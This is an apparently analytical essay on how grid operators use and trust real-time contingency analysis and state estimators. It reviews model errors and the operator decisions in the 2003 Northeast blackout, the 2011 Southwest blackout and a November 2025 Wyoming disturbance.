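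A solution exists at 1.1. If RTCA doesn't find it, the program may have started from a poor guess, run out of iterations, or kept switching a capacitor on and off. The engineer can then rule out collapse and call the failure numerical, but still has to check the solution because the contingency may be harmful. Here the voltage would fall to 0.859, below the 90% minimum that ISO-NE allows in the first seconds after an outage.

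Numerical failures also become more likely as the grid approaches its limit. At each step the solver divides by the rate at which power rises with angle, which is proportional to cos 2δ. With one line in service, cos 2δ is 0.69 at a load of 0.9, 0.47 at 1.1 and zero at 1.25. Dividing by a number near zero produces very large corrections, which can move the solver away from the solution. Operators are therefore most likely to see numerical failures when a true failure is close, so it is risky to dismiss an unsolved contingency because earlier ones were harmless.

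Model errors can cause both false alarms and missed collapses. Suppose the database gives the remaining line a reactance of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The modelled maximum load drops to 0.83, so at a load of 1.1 RTCA correctly finds that its equations have no solution, although the real grid would have one. If the database gives 0.2, the modelled maximum rises to 2.5. At a load of 1.5, RTCA then calculates a healthy voltage of 0.949, and the operator gets no warning that the real grid would collapse.

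Missing reactive limits on generators hide a collapse in the same way. Suppose a generator next to the load supplies reactive power to hold the voltage there at 1.0 per unit. With one line in service and a load of 1.5, it must supply 0.5. If it can supply only 0.2, the power flow equations for the real grid have no solution. But if the model omits the limit, the modelled generator supplies the full 0.5 and RTCA reports a voltage of 1.0. PacifiCorp's model had this fault before the Wyoming disturbance. The true limit varies by generator and shrinks as real power output rises, so Anderson and colleagues recommend basing the modelled limit on tests and operating experience.

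Some contingency programs use a linear approximation, which is faster because it ignores reactive power. The approximation always has a solution. In the example with a load of 1.5 and one line, it gives an angle of 34° and shows no sign of a voltage problem.

Engineers can often tell which kind of failure they have by repeating the study under different conditions. ISO-NE's study program can use a flat start, or stop after the line opens but before any automatic scheme acts. If a case with a load of 1.5 fails from every starting point but solves when the engineer cuts the load to just under 1.25, the limit is probably real, at least in the model. ISO-NE's operators also ask the local control centre whether its program solved the same contingency. A solution there is useful evidence but not proof, because the other model may lack the generator limits that caused the failure.

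NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) suggests monitoring the number of unsolved contingencies and the average number of iterations to judge RTCA's quality. Both can reveal a bad model, but they also rise when the grid is under stress, so a control room that treats every increase as a software fault could miss a real warning. The guidance also recommends checking the state estimate for bus mismatch, the difference between the power flowing into a bus and the power flowing out, which should be zero. A large mismatch can make the estimated flows inaccurate and carry the error into RTCA. Companies may give these figures only to support staff, in which case the operator sees the violation but not the reasons to doubt it.

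### Keeping the model up to date

Many of these errors begin with a change to the grid that never reached the model. The company making the change knows about it first. According to NERC, the reliability coordinator learns of it next and can tell every other company that models the area. NERC asks companies to announce new and removed equipment early enough for their neighbours to update their models. It also recommends a common file format and common names, because different vendors' systems may shorten the same substation's name differently. NERC's advice doesn't say how often to rebuild the model, and any interval leaves it out of date for a time. If a company loads a new model every eight weeks, a change that just misses one build will be missing from the model for the next eight weeks.

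Operators can also report errors. In New England, anyone in the control room who finds a wrong contingency definition tells the shift supervisor, who judges whether the report is valid and passes it to the control room manager. At the utility AEP, the group responsible for the state estimator and contingency analysis also maintains the operating model, according to the introduction of its manager at NERC's *Situational Awareness Technical Conference* (2021). That should make corrections faster, since the people who investigate a strange result can also change the data.

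Planners keep separate models for studying the grid in future years. *Data for Power System Modeling*, from Texas RE, which oversees reliability in most of Texas, explains how planners get the data for these models. Planning coordinators and transmission planners jointly specify what they need, and the owners of generators and transmission lines submit it at least once every 13 calendar months.

Operating and planning models come to differ because different staff usually maintain them on different schedules and for different purposes. The operating model has to show every breaker in today's grid, while a planning model often represents a whole substation as one or two buses and may include lines not yet built. If two groups enter the same transformer separately, one can correct its impedance without the other knowing. After the 2011 blackout, investigators recommended making the values in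 the western grid's two models consistent and reviewing them regularly.

This drift matters to operators because an engineer may use a planning model to check RTCA. When the two disagree, the cause may be an old impedance in the planning model rather than an error in RTCA. For the Coachella Valley transformers, the two results would have differed by about 16% even if both programs had worked perfectly.

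Measurements offer an independent check on some of the data. Chen, Sarma and colleagues (2010) describe how engineers at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, used state estimator results to find wrong impedances and topology errors in the network model. For planning models, *Reliability Standard MOD-033-1*, the first version of a NERC standard, requires planning coordinators to compare a simulation with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 calendar months. They may use a state estimator case or other real-time data for the comparison, but the estimator's case depends on the operating model. If the planning and operating models contain the same wrong impedance, the simulation and the estimator case may agree, and only the raw meter readings will show the error.

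Neither check tests a rating, a contingency definition or a reactive limit that the generator hasn't recently reached. Generator data are a particular weakness. In April 2025, NERC reported that some planning models of plants that connect through power electronics, such as wind and solar farms, did not reflect how the plants behaved, partly because the models had not always been checked against commissioning tests or recordings of disturbances. Some owners relied mainly on manufacturers, consultants or vendors for the models. In *Inverter Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, MRO, which oversees grid reliability in the middle of the continent, attributes many of these problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. The findings concern planning models, but the same owners also supply data for operating models. WECC also found mismatches between modelled generator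 values and test data in its 2026 inquiry.

### How much of a neighbour's grid to include

The model is hardest to maintain outside a company's own territory. The simplest way to represent a neighbour is to put an imaginary generator at the end of each tie line and have it supply whatever the meter there reads. This reproduces the present flows exactly, but the generator's output doesn't change after an outage. In the three-line example, suppose a neighbour owns line 3 and the model replaces it with a fixed 60 MW. When RTCA removes line 1, it puts the remaining 120 MW on line 2 and reports a nuisance violation, because line 3 would really take part of the extra flow. RTCA also cannot test the loss of line 3, because line 3 isn't in the model. If line 2 could carry only 80 MW, losing line 3 would overload it, and RTCA would give no warning.

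The 2011 inquiry found that several transmission operators could see only one or two buses beyond their own borders. One was the Imperial Irrigation District, in the desert east of San Diego, whose RTCA represented its neighbours by imaginary generators of this kind. When a neighbour's 500 kV line tripped, about 168 MW, or 12% of its flow, moved onto the district's 92 kV network. The district's operators did not learn in real time that the line had tripped, and RTCA had not accurately forecast the effect beforehand. California's main grid operator also had a limited view of the district. It could see no further than the end of one tie line, so it couldn't prepare for the loss of the district's transformers.

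The inquiry recommended that companies share more real-time data and model more of the grid around them. Larger models also have drawbacks, as the state estimator failures that NERC described in 2018 showed. More detail helps only if someone keeps it correct and there is enough telemetry to support it. A large, poorly maintained model can be worse than a crude one because it may stop RTCA altogether.

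Current practice varies. ISO-NE's estimator includes models of the New York and New Brunswick grids, and its control room keeps and periodically reviews a list of selected outside contingencies at least two buses beyond the New England tie stations. In its 2026 report, WECC asks reliability coordinators to verify how far they should model into each other's areas but gives no distance.

Distance in buses is only a rough guide. For each contingency they study, ISO-NE's operators calculate a distribution factor, which is the change in flow on the overloaded element divided by the flow the lost element was carrying. In the three-line example, line 3 was carrying 60 MW and its loss adds 30 MW to line 2, so the factor is 50%. A company could use the same figure to decide which outside lines to model. A factor of 2% on a line carrying 100 MW adds only 2 MW, which the company could probably ignore.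 The 12% in 2011 came from a line carrying about 1,370 MW, and the resulting 168 MW was more than the normal rating of one Coachella Valley transformer. The factors change whenever another line goes out of service, and a distant line can sometimes become important, so the company would have to recalculate them for major outages.

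## The blackouts of 2003 and 2011

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario. On 8 September 2011, another cut power to about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and Baja California. Before each blackout, one control room had lost its state estimator and another had a contingency analysis program that its operators did not look at. Official inquiries reconstructed both afternoons almost minute by minute, and for 2003 they also had recordings of the operators' phone calls. The inquiries described in detail what operators did with their tools, but explained much less about why they did it.

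### MISO's estimator, 12:15 to 16:04

In 2003, MISO was the reliability coordinator for 37 operating areas in the Midwest, including FirstEnergy's, where the blackout began. MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and RTCA less often. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, MISO considered both tools still under development. FMLink's *Improved state estimator gives Midwest ISO comprehensive view of power grid* (2004) reports that the finished estimator went into operation on 31 December 2003.

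The trouble began when a 230 kV line belonging to the utility Cinergy tripped at 12:12, according to EZ-pdh's *EE420 Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*, a training company's reprint of NERC's technical analysis. MISO's estimator was supposed to receive line statuses automatically, but nobody had yet set up the link for this line, so the model still showed it in service. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. An analyst corrected the line's status by hand and had a good estimate by 13:00 and a good RTCA run by 13:07. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that started the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

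At 14:02 the Stuart–Atlanta line, a 345 kV line in southern Ohio, touched a tree and tripped. It was in the territory of PJM, a neighbouring reliability coordinator, and its status was not linked to MISO's estimator either. At about 14:40 MISO's staff noticed that the estimator was not running and turned the trigger back on, but the program failed to solve. By 15:09 a system engineer suspected the Stuart–Atlanta line, but an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. The company that monitored the line had not posted the outage to NERC's shared database of equipment outages. The engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line modelled as in service for another 20 minutes, until the operator phoned PJM and learned that it had tripped.

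After the line's status was corrected, the estimator solved, and a manual run of RTCA succeeded at 15:41. According to the Task Force, both programs were back in full automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. But according to NERC's July 2004 report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, RTCA did not return to proper automatic operation until after the blackout.

The outage mattered most after 15:05, when FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line tripped. The Task Force's simulations indicate that just before then the grid could have withstood any of more than 800 contingencies. Afterwards it was no longer N-1 secure, because losing the Hanna–Juniper line would have pushed the Star–Juniper line above its emergency limit. MISO had no contingency analysis to show this danger for the first 36 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin tripped, and Hanna–Juniper tripped during that time,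 at 15:32.

Forgetting to turn the trigger back on probably caused a longer delay than it seems. With the trigger on, the estimator would have failed by about 14:07, five minutes after the Stuart–Atlanta trip, instead of at 14:40. Staff took 61 minutes after the 14:40 failure to get RTCA working. If the repair had taken as long from 14:07, RTCA would have returned at about 15:08, about 24 minutes before Hanna–Juniper tripped.

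MISO's staff began repairing the state estimator each time they found it had failed, which suggests they had not given up on it. But for an hour and a half after 13:07, nobody noticed that no new results were arriving. The operators may not yet have relied on the program because it was still unfinished.

MISO's operators also had a tool that monitored selected groups of lines, but it took its line outages from a shared database that companies did not have to update in real time. NERC calculates that with current data the tool would have shown the threat to Star–Juniper by 15:10. At 15:36 MISO phoned FirstEnergy to warn of the overload that would follow the loss of Hanna–Juniper, but that line had already been out for four minutes.

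### Several hundred violations around 15:00

The Task Force reports that MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations around 15:00 that day, including some on FirstEnergy's system. MISO's operators discussed the FirstEnergy violations with PJM, but the Task Force found no indication that MISO dealt with the problem.

This is hard to reconcile with the Task Force's own timeline, in which RTCA had no good solution between 13:07 and 15:41. The box cites an interview with a MISO staff member, who may have been thinking of the 15:41 run. RTCA may also have started from one of the estimator's failed solutions, in which case many of the violations could have been false. The Task Force's simulation of conditions just before 15:05 found no violations for any of its 800 contingencies, although MISO may have tested other contingencies or used different limits.

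If most of the violations were false, the operators had good reason to discount the list, and a real warning about FirstEnergy would have been hard to pick out. If the list came from the 15:41 run, many of the violations may have been real, but three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines were already out of service by then. No published statement from the operators shows which explanation is right. The episode is the closest thing in the 2003 record to operators disregarding RTCA results they had seen, but it is uncertain when the list was produced, how accurate it was and how the operators handled it.

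AEP, a utility whose grid adjoins FirstEnergy's, did have a working contingency analysis. At about 15:33 an AEP operator saw that the loss of the Sammis–Star line would overload the line from Star to South Canton. Two minutes later AEP asked PJM to reduce the flow on the line by 350 MW, using a procedure that cuts scheduled power sales. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so the operators tried to confirm why this one was so large. The Star–South Canton line tripped at 15:41, before they had finished.

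The checking made little difference. The procedure normally takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and investigators later found that it would barely have reduced the flow, most of which was serving local customers. AEP's operator had believed a correct warning and acted on it almost at once, but only disconnecting load around Cleveland would have helped.

### FirstEnergy's contingency analysis

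FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis program and its own state estimator, which ran every 30 minutes. The Task Force writes in an endnote that the company had had problems with automatic contingency analysis since installing the system in 1995, so operators or engineers ran the analysis by hand. The company expected them to do so whenever there were questions about the state of the grid. The investigators concluded from interviews that the program was "likely running but not consulted" that afternoon.

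The main text of the same report, however, states that FirstEnergy performed no contingency analysis after losing a large generator, Eastlake 5, at 13:31 or after the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, and that the company did not routinely conduct such studies. NERC also found that FirstEnergy had no practice of running the analysis manually as an effective alternative to the automatic cycle. The accounts agree that nobody used the program that afternoon, but they do not establish whether it had produced results that someone could have read.

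FirstEnergy's operators may have avoided the program because eight years of trouble had convinced them its results were unreliable. But operators also stop using a program they have to start by hand when they see no need for it. Under the company's rule, they were to run it when they had questions about the grid, and for most of the afternoon they had few. Their alarm system had failed at 14:14 without their knowledge, so they did not know that Harding–Chamberlin had tripped. A program that ran automatically every few minutes would have tested the grid's new condition even though nobody suspected a problem.

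Running contingency analysis earlier would not necessarily have helped. If the Task Force's simulations are right, a correct analysis at any time from the loss of Eastlake 5 until 15:05 would probably have shown the grid to be secure. The operators needed to run it between 15:05 and 15:32, when they had the least reason to think of it. Even then the result might have been wrong, because the investigators could not determine whether FirstEnergy's state estimator and contingency analysis were receiving up-to-date line statuses. If they were not, the analysis would have treated Harding–Chamberlin as still in service.

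In September 2003, investigators asked Steve Morgan, a FirstEnergy vice president, whether the operators knew, after Hanna–Juniper tripped, that losing Star–South Canton would put them outside their limits. Morgan answered that they would have needed an on-demand contingency analysis to know, and that there did not appear to have been time to run one. The two lines tripped nine and a half minutes apart. When pressed, he agreed that the operators presumably could have run the analysis if the state estimator solved and its data were current. He did not say that they had considered running it and decided against it.

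### Trust in a silent alarm system

The phone recordings contain clear examples of FirstEnergy's operators disbelieving the people who called them. At 14:32 AEP phoned to report that the Star–South Canton line had tripped and reclosed five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of this on their system. AEP called again at 15:19, after confirming that a relay had operated at its end of the line. The FirstEnergy operator replied that he saw no problem, since he had no trouble or alarms on his side.

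The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that their grid was healthy. According to EZ-pdh's reprint, they unknowingly used outdated information to discount what others told them about the growing problems. They had no wall map of the grid to show lines going out. FirstEnergy's computer support staff knew by 14:54 that two servers had failed, but did not tell the operators. When the staff restarted a server at 15:08, they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

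The alarm software had failed several times before. In October 2003 one employee with experience as a real-time operator told the investigators that its failure on 14 August did not surprise him. Yet the control room received no new alarms for about 90 minutes before anyone reported a fault, on an afternoon when scores of routine ones would normally have appeared. The earlier failures had evidently not made the operators suspicious enough to notice that the alarms had stopped. An alarm system that fails silently looks the same as one with nothing to report, so bad experience may make operators more wary of false alarms than of missing ones.

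At 15:42 an operator told the support staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. The operators then had good reason to doubt their screens, although most of the underlying data were still correct. Support staff discussed a complete restart with them but decided against it because it would have disabled more of the system's functions when the grid already looked precarious.

A later disagreement came from different data. At 15:56 PJM phoned FirstEnergy to report that the Sammis–Star line was above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm this. PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA for the line, while FirstEnergy used 1,310 MVA. A flow of 1,200 MVA, for example, would be 112% of PJM's limit but 92% of FirstEnergy's, so each control room could trust its own tools completely and still conclude that the other was mistaken. The line tripped ten minutes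 after the call, and the cascade began.

### The unopened display of 8 September 2011

The 2011 blackout began on a hot afternoon, when a 500 kV line carrying power from Arizona towards San Diego tripped at about 15:27 Pacific time. Some of its flow moved onto the 92 kV network of the Imperial Irrigation District, which draws power from the larger grid through two transformers at Coachella Valley and a third at Ramon.

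Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, the district's RTCA calculated that losing one of the Coachella Valley transformers would load the other to about 139% of its normal rating. The result appeared only on a display that operators had to open manually, and they did not have it open.

The table compares the calculated loading with the transformer's ratings.

| | Share of normal rating | Loading (MVA) |
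|---|---|---|
| Normal rating | 100% | 150 |
| Emergency rating | 110% | 165 |
| Relay disconnects the transformer | 127% | 190.5 |
| RTCA result for the loss of the other transformer | 139% | 208.5 |

At 139% loading, the protection would have disconnected the second transformer before an operator could respond. If the relay had been set at 150%, the transformer would have stayed in service and the operators would have had some time to start local generators. The inquiry criticised the district for leaving so little margin between the emergency rating and the relay setting. To secure the network in advance, the operators would have had to cut the second transformer's RTCA-predicted loading by 43.5 MVA, to its emergency rating.

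RTCA had shown the same warning on several other days that summer. For overloads inside its own network, the district usually planned a response and carried it out only if the equipment failed. That could not work here because the relays would act before the operators could. The row on the RTCA display would not have made this obvious, since RTCA does not normally simulate such follow-on trips.

The warning concerned the loss of a transformer, but the blackout began with the loss of the 500 kV line, whose effect the district's RTCA could not forecast accurately with its narrow model. Even so, adding local generation in response to the warning would also have left both transformers less heavily loaded when the line tripped. The inquiry concluded that such measures might have prevented the cascade. Instead, both Coachella Valley transformers tripped within 40 seconds of the line, and the blackout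 was complete within 11 minutes.

It is hard to tell from these facts what the operators thought of RTCA. They did not read the result that day, so they cannot have judged it false. They may have stopped opening the display after a summer of identical warnings and no transformer failures. They may also have left it closed because they had never been told to keep it open, or because they were confident that the plan to act afterwards covered every such case.

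### An estimator lost without notice

Also on 8 September 2011, the Lower Colorado region of the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Southwest, lost its state estimator at 13:59, and RTCA with it. Both tools were still down when the 500 kV line tripped 88 minutes later. The agency told neither the reliability coordinator nor the neighbouring operators.

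The agency's operators had no results to trust or distrust. The agency did not tell the other control rooms, so they had no reason to think it had stopped checking its own contingencies. A call would have allowed the reliability coordinator to watch that part of the grid more closely, although the coordinator's model had the wrong impedance for the Coachella Valley transformers. FirstEnergy's operators had been in a similar position in 2003, when their computer staff knew about the failed servers and did not tell them.

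### How the episodes sort

The table sorts the episodes by the four situations described earlier: no result, a missed result, a discounted result, and a wrong result that operators believed.

| Episode | Situation | What is known about the operators' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| MISO's estimator and RTCA, 2003 | No result | Staff repaired the tools but were slow to notice that they had stopped |
| Several hundred violations at MISO, 2003 | Unclear: possibly discounted, possibly wrong | One interview, which conflicts with the timeline |
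| FirstEnergy's contingency analysis, 2003 | Missed, or no result if nobody ran it | A history of trouble, but no testimony that this was why nobody used it |
| FirstEnergy's silent alarms, 2003 | Believed a wrong result | Recorded calls in which operators relied on the absence of alarms |
| AEP's overload warning, 2003 | None: AEP believed it and acted | The request for relief went out within about two minutes |
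| Imperial Irrigation District's RTCA warning, 2011 | Missed | The operators did not have the display open |
| The district's plans to act afterwards, 2011 | Closest to believing something wrong | The plans assumed time that the relays did not allow |
| Western's lost estimator, 2011 | No result | Nothing to believe or doubt |

Most of this record is about tools that were not working or that nobody used. It contains no confirmed case of an operator reading an RTCA result, judging it false and ignoring it. The violations at MISO might be such a case, and distrust may explain why FirstEnergy neglected its program, but neither inference is secure. The best-documented mistaken belief is the trust FirstEnergy's operators placed in their own alarms.

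The inquiries seldom establish why operators acted as they did, partly because they had a different purpose. The Task Force looked for causes in the conduct of the organisations responsible for anticipating and preparing for problems. It found, for example, that FirstEnergy did not routinely use an effective contingency analysis. That finding holds whether the operators distrusted the program, had never got into the habit of running it, or were too busy. It supported a recommendation that the company run the analysis, but it does not show whether a more accurate program would have changed what the operators did.

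The evidence on beliefs is also uneven. The calls were recorded as they happened, but the interviews took place weeks later, when interviewees knew how the afternoon had ended and that their employer might be blamed. Written logs can also mislead. One FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but according to EZ-pdh's reprint, he probably wrote it afterwards, referring to the last alarm he had received. If he had written it at 14:14, he would have known about the failure for an hour and a half and told nobody.

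### Hindsight and selection

The investigators knew which lines later tripped, so they could tell which warnings mattered. No operator in the control room had the Task Force's list of about a dozen calls to FirstEnergy between 14:32 and 15:56, which makes the danger look obvious when read in sequence. The operator responsible for voltages worked across the hall from the transmission operators, and they kept separate handwritten logs. Some of the calls were also misleading, such as a report from a tree-trimming crew that named the wrong line.

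Hindsight also affects claims about what a working tool would have achieved. NERC treats each cause it lists as necessary to the blackout, such that removing any one could have prevented it. In discussing MISO's estimator, NERC argues that a working RTCA would have revealed the violation after 15:05 and let MISO inform FirstEnergy in time for both to act. But at 15:19 FirstEnergy's operators were still dismissing AEP's report of a line trip that a relay had confirmed. They might also have dismissed a call from MISO about an overload that had not yet happened. NERC observes that the operators would have been more receptive if they had known that their alarms had failed.

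Another problem is that inquiries follow blackouts, so they examine the rare days when a missing or unread result preceded one. Suppose a control room gets a serious RTCA warning on 1,000 days, its operators disregard it on 900 of them, and a single blackout occurs, on one of those 900 days. An inquiry would find that the operators had ignored a warning before the only blackout. But the risk on such a day was 1 in 900, and even if their response had made no difference, a blackout would have had a 90% chance of falling on a day when they disregarded the warning.

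The real numbers are unknown, but for 2011 we know about some of the days without a blackout that inquiries usually leave out. The district's RTCA had warned about the Coachella Valley transformers on several earlier days, and no blackout followed. The 500 kV line had also tripped before, most recently on 7 July 2011, without causing a cascade. Anyone who judged by those days would have thought the warnings unimportant and the line's loss harmless, and would have been right every time until 8 September.

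## The Wyoming disturbance of November 2025

At 12:43 on 13 November 2025, an operator at PacifiCorp opened a circuit breaker to take a 500 kV line out of service for maintenance. Within six seconds, about 250,000 customers in Wyoming, South Dakota, Montana and Nebraska had lost power. Unlike the inquiries into the 2003 and 2011 blackouts, the WECC and NERC inquiry, published on 8 June 2026, found that control room staff had read a correct RTCA warning and doubted it.

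Wyoming produces about 12 times as much energy as it consumes and exports the rest over long transmission lines. Two 500 kV lines, Aeolus–Clover and Aeolus–Anticline, carry wind and thermal power from the Aeolus substation in southern Wyoming. If one of them opens, much of its flow moves to the other. The area lies on the boundary, or seam, between two reliability coordinators. RC West oversees PacifiCorp, and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) oversees the neighbouring federal and private networks. November is a maintenance month, and seven 230 kV lines in the area were already out of service.

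### A one-hour outage that slipped past noon

PacifiCorp wanted to return one shunt reactor (a coil that holds voltage down) to service and take out another, both at stations along the Aeolus–Clover line. The line had to be de-energized from 08:00 to 09:00 for the work. The operator had already begun switching when they learned that the crew would not reach one of the stations until noon.

After the delay, the previous day's studies no longer applied. PacifiCorp had studied a single hour, using generation levels copied from a recent peak. RC West had studied all 24 hours with forecast wind, but assumed the line would be out only in the early morning. The wind forecast for noon was more than 1,000 MW higher than the forecast for 08:00, and by the time of the switching, generation was about 150% of the level PacifiCorp had studied. Nobody had prepared a plan for taking the line out in those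 conditions, so the control rooms had to rely on their real-time tools.

The new start time also clashed with another job. At 09:50 the Rocky Mountain region of the Western Area Power Administration took a busbar at its Miracle Mile substation out of service, along with one of two parallel 115 kV lines to Alcova. SPP's studies showed the remaining 115 kV line loaded to as much as 138% of its rating if the two outages overlapped and PacifiCorp then lost its other 500 kV line. SPP and Western first estimated that PacifiCorp would have to cut about 400 MW of wind, but RC West later put the figure at 820 MW. PacifiCorp delayed the cut because a large telecommunications failure in southern Utah made it hard to raise generation elsewhere to replace the wind.

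Then Western had trouble with its own equipment, abandoned the job and returned the busbar to service at 11:56. RC West told PacifiCorp that it could hold off on the wind reductions. PacifiCorp took this to mean that the 500 kV outage no longer required any reduction, but RC West still expected PacifiCorp to reduce wind before opening the line. They had been discussing the reductions as a remedy for the 115 kV overload, and neither had yet seen a voltage problem on the 500 kV lines.

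### Why raising a setpoint made the three models disagree

PacifiCorp's remedial action scheme trips wind farms when a 500 kV line at Aeolus opens and the flow is above a threshold called the arming setpoint. A planned opening could also trigger it, and someone would have to reset the generators' lockouts by hand at the station. To avoid this, PacifiCorp raised the setpoint above the actual flow, as its operating manual provided, but this also disarmed the scheme for a real fault on either line.

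The planned switching was one of the contingencies on RTCA's list, so the result for Aeolus–Clover was now a forecast of what would happen when the operator carried out the switching.

The earlier example of two equal lines, where losing one at a load of 1.5 units caused a collapse, shows how much depended on the scheme. The three control rooms' models resembled three versions of that example. In the first, the scheme trips 0.6 units of generation, which leaves 0.9 on the remaining line at a voltage of 0.92. In the second, the scheme is off and the equations have no solution. In the third, the scheme is also off, but the equations have a solution because the model wrongly lets a nearby generator supply as much reactive power as the calculation needs.

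| Control room | The scheme in its model | RTCA result for the loss of Aeolus–Clover | What staff concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | Armed, and trips wind farms | No violation | Nothing to worry about |
| RC West | Trips nothing, although staff believed it was armed | Low voltage, then solved, then unsolved | The results might be invalid |
| PacifiCorp | Off, as staff intended | Solved with Aeolus at 450 kV, but no alarm | The line could come out |

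SPP's calculation was sound, but it was based on outdated grid conditions. SPP could not see whether the scheme was armed and assumed that it was unless RC West said otherwise. RC West did not know that the scheme's status had changed, so it could not tell SPP.

### RC West doubts a true warning

Around noon, RC West had seen no problem with the outage. Its first RTCA run after PacifiCorp raised the setpoint showed low voltages around Aeolus and Anticline. WECC describes the breach at the Anticline 500 kV bus as up to 120% of the emergency low-voltage limit. RC West's staff also noticed that the scheme tripped no generation in the solution.

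RC West's staff had no reason to think the scheme was disarmed. PacifiCorp had not phoned, the outage notes did not mention the setpoint, and RC West's software had no alarm for the change. One display did show the scheme's status, with a white box that changed from solid to empty. Staff who believed the scheme was armed could easily have mistaken its absence from the solution for a modelling fault.

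RTCA also had a poor record in the area. In the previous two months it had failed to solve about 64 contingencies, roughly one a day, all of which offline studies had cleared. Staff had used workarounds to get the model to solve, but nobody had fully fixed the underlying faults. In WECC's view, this record and the poor visibility of the scheme raised doubts that kept RC West from recognising that the grid was no longer N-1 secure and from telling PacifiCorp to wait.

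The earlier cases had produced no usable numbers, whereas the first warning on 13 November was a low voltage calculated from a case that had solved. WECC does not say whether the staff considered this difference.

They asked an operations engineer to check the warning with an offline study. The engineer got the study to solve but was not satisfied with the results and intended to investigate further. An offline study had settled the matter in the earlier cases, but this time nobody had confirmed or ruled out RC West's warning, and PacifiCorp was still preparing to switch.

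At 12:20 RC West phoned PacifiCorp and asked about the telecommunications failure and whether PacifiCorp would postpone the line outage until after the repair, which would take at least three hours. PacifiCorp answered that it still planned to take the line out of service soon. WECC's account of the call mentions neither the low voltages nor the scheme. RC West did not mean the call as permission to go ahead, but it did not tell PacifiCorp to stop.

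Also at 12:20, the data link that brought Western's readings from SPP to RC West failed for 64 minutes. RC West's last RTCA runs before the switching may therefore have used frozen readings for part of the area. In the next run, the Aeolus–Clover contingency solved but three others nearby did not. In the last run, none of the four solved. Results can change like this between runs when the grid is close to a real limit, but the change could easily look like a numerical fault. Staff at the two control rooms did not speak to each other again before PacifiCorp opened the breaker.

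### PacifiCorp believes a false all-clear

PacifiCorp had a reasonable method for deciding how much wind to cut. With the scheme disarmed, its staff ran RTCA and looked for violations. If they found any, they would lower generation in the study until the violations cleared, then make the same reduction on the real grid before switching. On 13 November several runs showed no violations, so the staff cut no wind.

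Three faults caused this result. First, 43% of the modelled units had no working reactive limits, which held the calculated voltage up.

Even so, the calculated voltage at Aeolus was 450 kV, about 13% below the normal 520 kV. The second fault was that nobody had enabled the low-voltage alarm for these buses since PacifiCorp commissioned them in 2020. The third fault was incorrect flags on the Aeolus–Clover contingency and several others in the area, which kept RTCA from monitoring them and raising alarms as staff expected.

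Enabling the alarm might not have been enough. The operators would have seen the violation and started lowering wind output in the study. But the model overstated the generators' reactive support, so the simulated voltage would probably have returned to normal too soon, and the operators might have made too small a cut on the real grid.

PacifiCorp knew that the telecommunications failure was affecting its state estimator in southern Utah, and it told RC West that it would monitor a contingency analysis tool that RC West hosts for other companies. WECC does not report what that tool showed. Because of the failure, PacifiCorp's shift supervisor also took over the switching from the operator handling it.

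RC West and PacifiCorp therefore had contradictory results for the same event, and RC West doubted its own even though they were correct, while PacifiCorp believed its incorrect results. Their past experience with the tools helps explain why. RC West's staff had seen about 64 warnings come to nothing. PacifiCorp's tools had been equally misleading, possibly for five years, but their errors were missing alarms, which operators had no way to count.

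General advice to trust RTCA more would have helped RC West but made PacifiCorp's mistake more likely. Comparing results would have helped both. If RC West had told PacifiCorp the voltage its results showed for Anticline, PacifiCorp could have replied that the scheme was off, which would have explained RC West's strange solution. RC West's figure would also have given PacifiCorp a reason to check the voltages in its own results.

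### Six seconds and the hours after

The breaker opened at 12:43:34. The flow shifted to Aeolus–Anticline, and the area did not have enough reactive power to support the voltage. The voltage at Aeolus collapsed in about a third of a second, and relays tripped the second 500 kV line. Thirteen 230 and 115 kV lines then tripped. By then, 623 milliseconds after the breaker opened, north-eastern Wyoming and part of South Dakota had separated from the rest of the western grid.

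This island had about 4,500 MW of generation running but only 1,000 MW of load. Frequency at the Dave Johnston coal plant rose to 62.76 Hz, the plant's units tripped, and the island collapsed. In all, the grid lost 33 transmission lines, about 1,120 MW of load and 4,853 MW of generation. Black Hills Energy's entire northern network went dark. According to Cowboy State Daily's *It Could Take Months To Pinpoint What Caused Massive Power Outage* (2025), the disturbance also started at least seven fires in Sheridan County, and hospitals in the region ran on emergency generators.

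The collapse was too fast for any operator to intervene, so any remedy had to be in place before the switching.

During the restoration, operators again had missing or misleading information. RC West's state estimator failed to converge because of the broken data link and the many tripped lines, so its staff could not see how large the outage was. They decided at first they did not need their restoration plan. PacifiCorp reclosed the Aeolus–Anticline line within three minutes, and the voltage at Anticline rose to 587 kV because so little load was connected.

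At 13:00 PacifiCorp re-energised Black Hills Energy's northern network without telling the company. Black Hills Energy did not notice at once because it had a long queue of unacknowledged alarms and its display took line status from breaker positions, so the dead lines had appeared to be in service all along. The network lost power a second time at 14:18, and PacifiCorp re-energised it six minutes later, again without warning.

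PacifiCorp also sent power to the Dave Johnston plant while one generator, which had almost stopped turning, was still connected. The power drove the generator as a motor and seriously damaged it. Bleizeffer (2026) reported in *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* that the generator was still out of service the following July, so the company had to replace about 300 MW. Restoration went more smoothly after SPP put the companies on one call at 14:16, and the last customers had power again by 22:06.

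### How much of this was distrust

WECC names 12 main contributors, four mostly about the restoration and eight about the outage itself. One of the eight is that persistent RTCA problems and the workarounds for them had weakened operators' confidence in the tool. The other seven include poor communication about the outage, incomplete models across the seam, PacifiCorp's practice of bypassing the scheme, the three different assumptions about that scheme, and the errors in PacifiCorp's RTCA.

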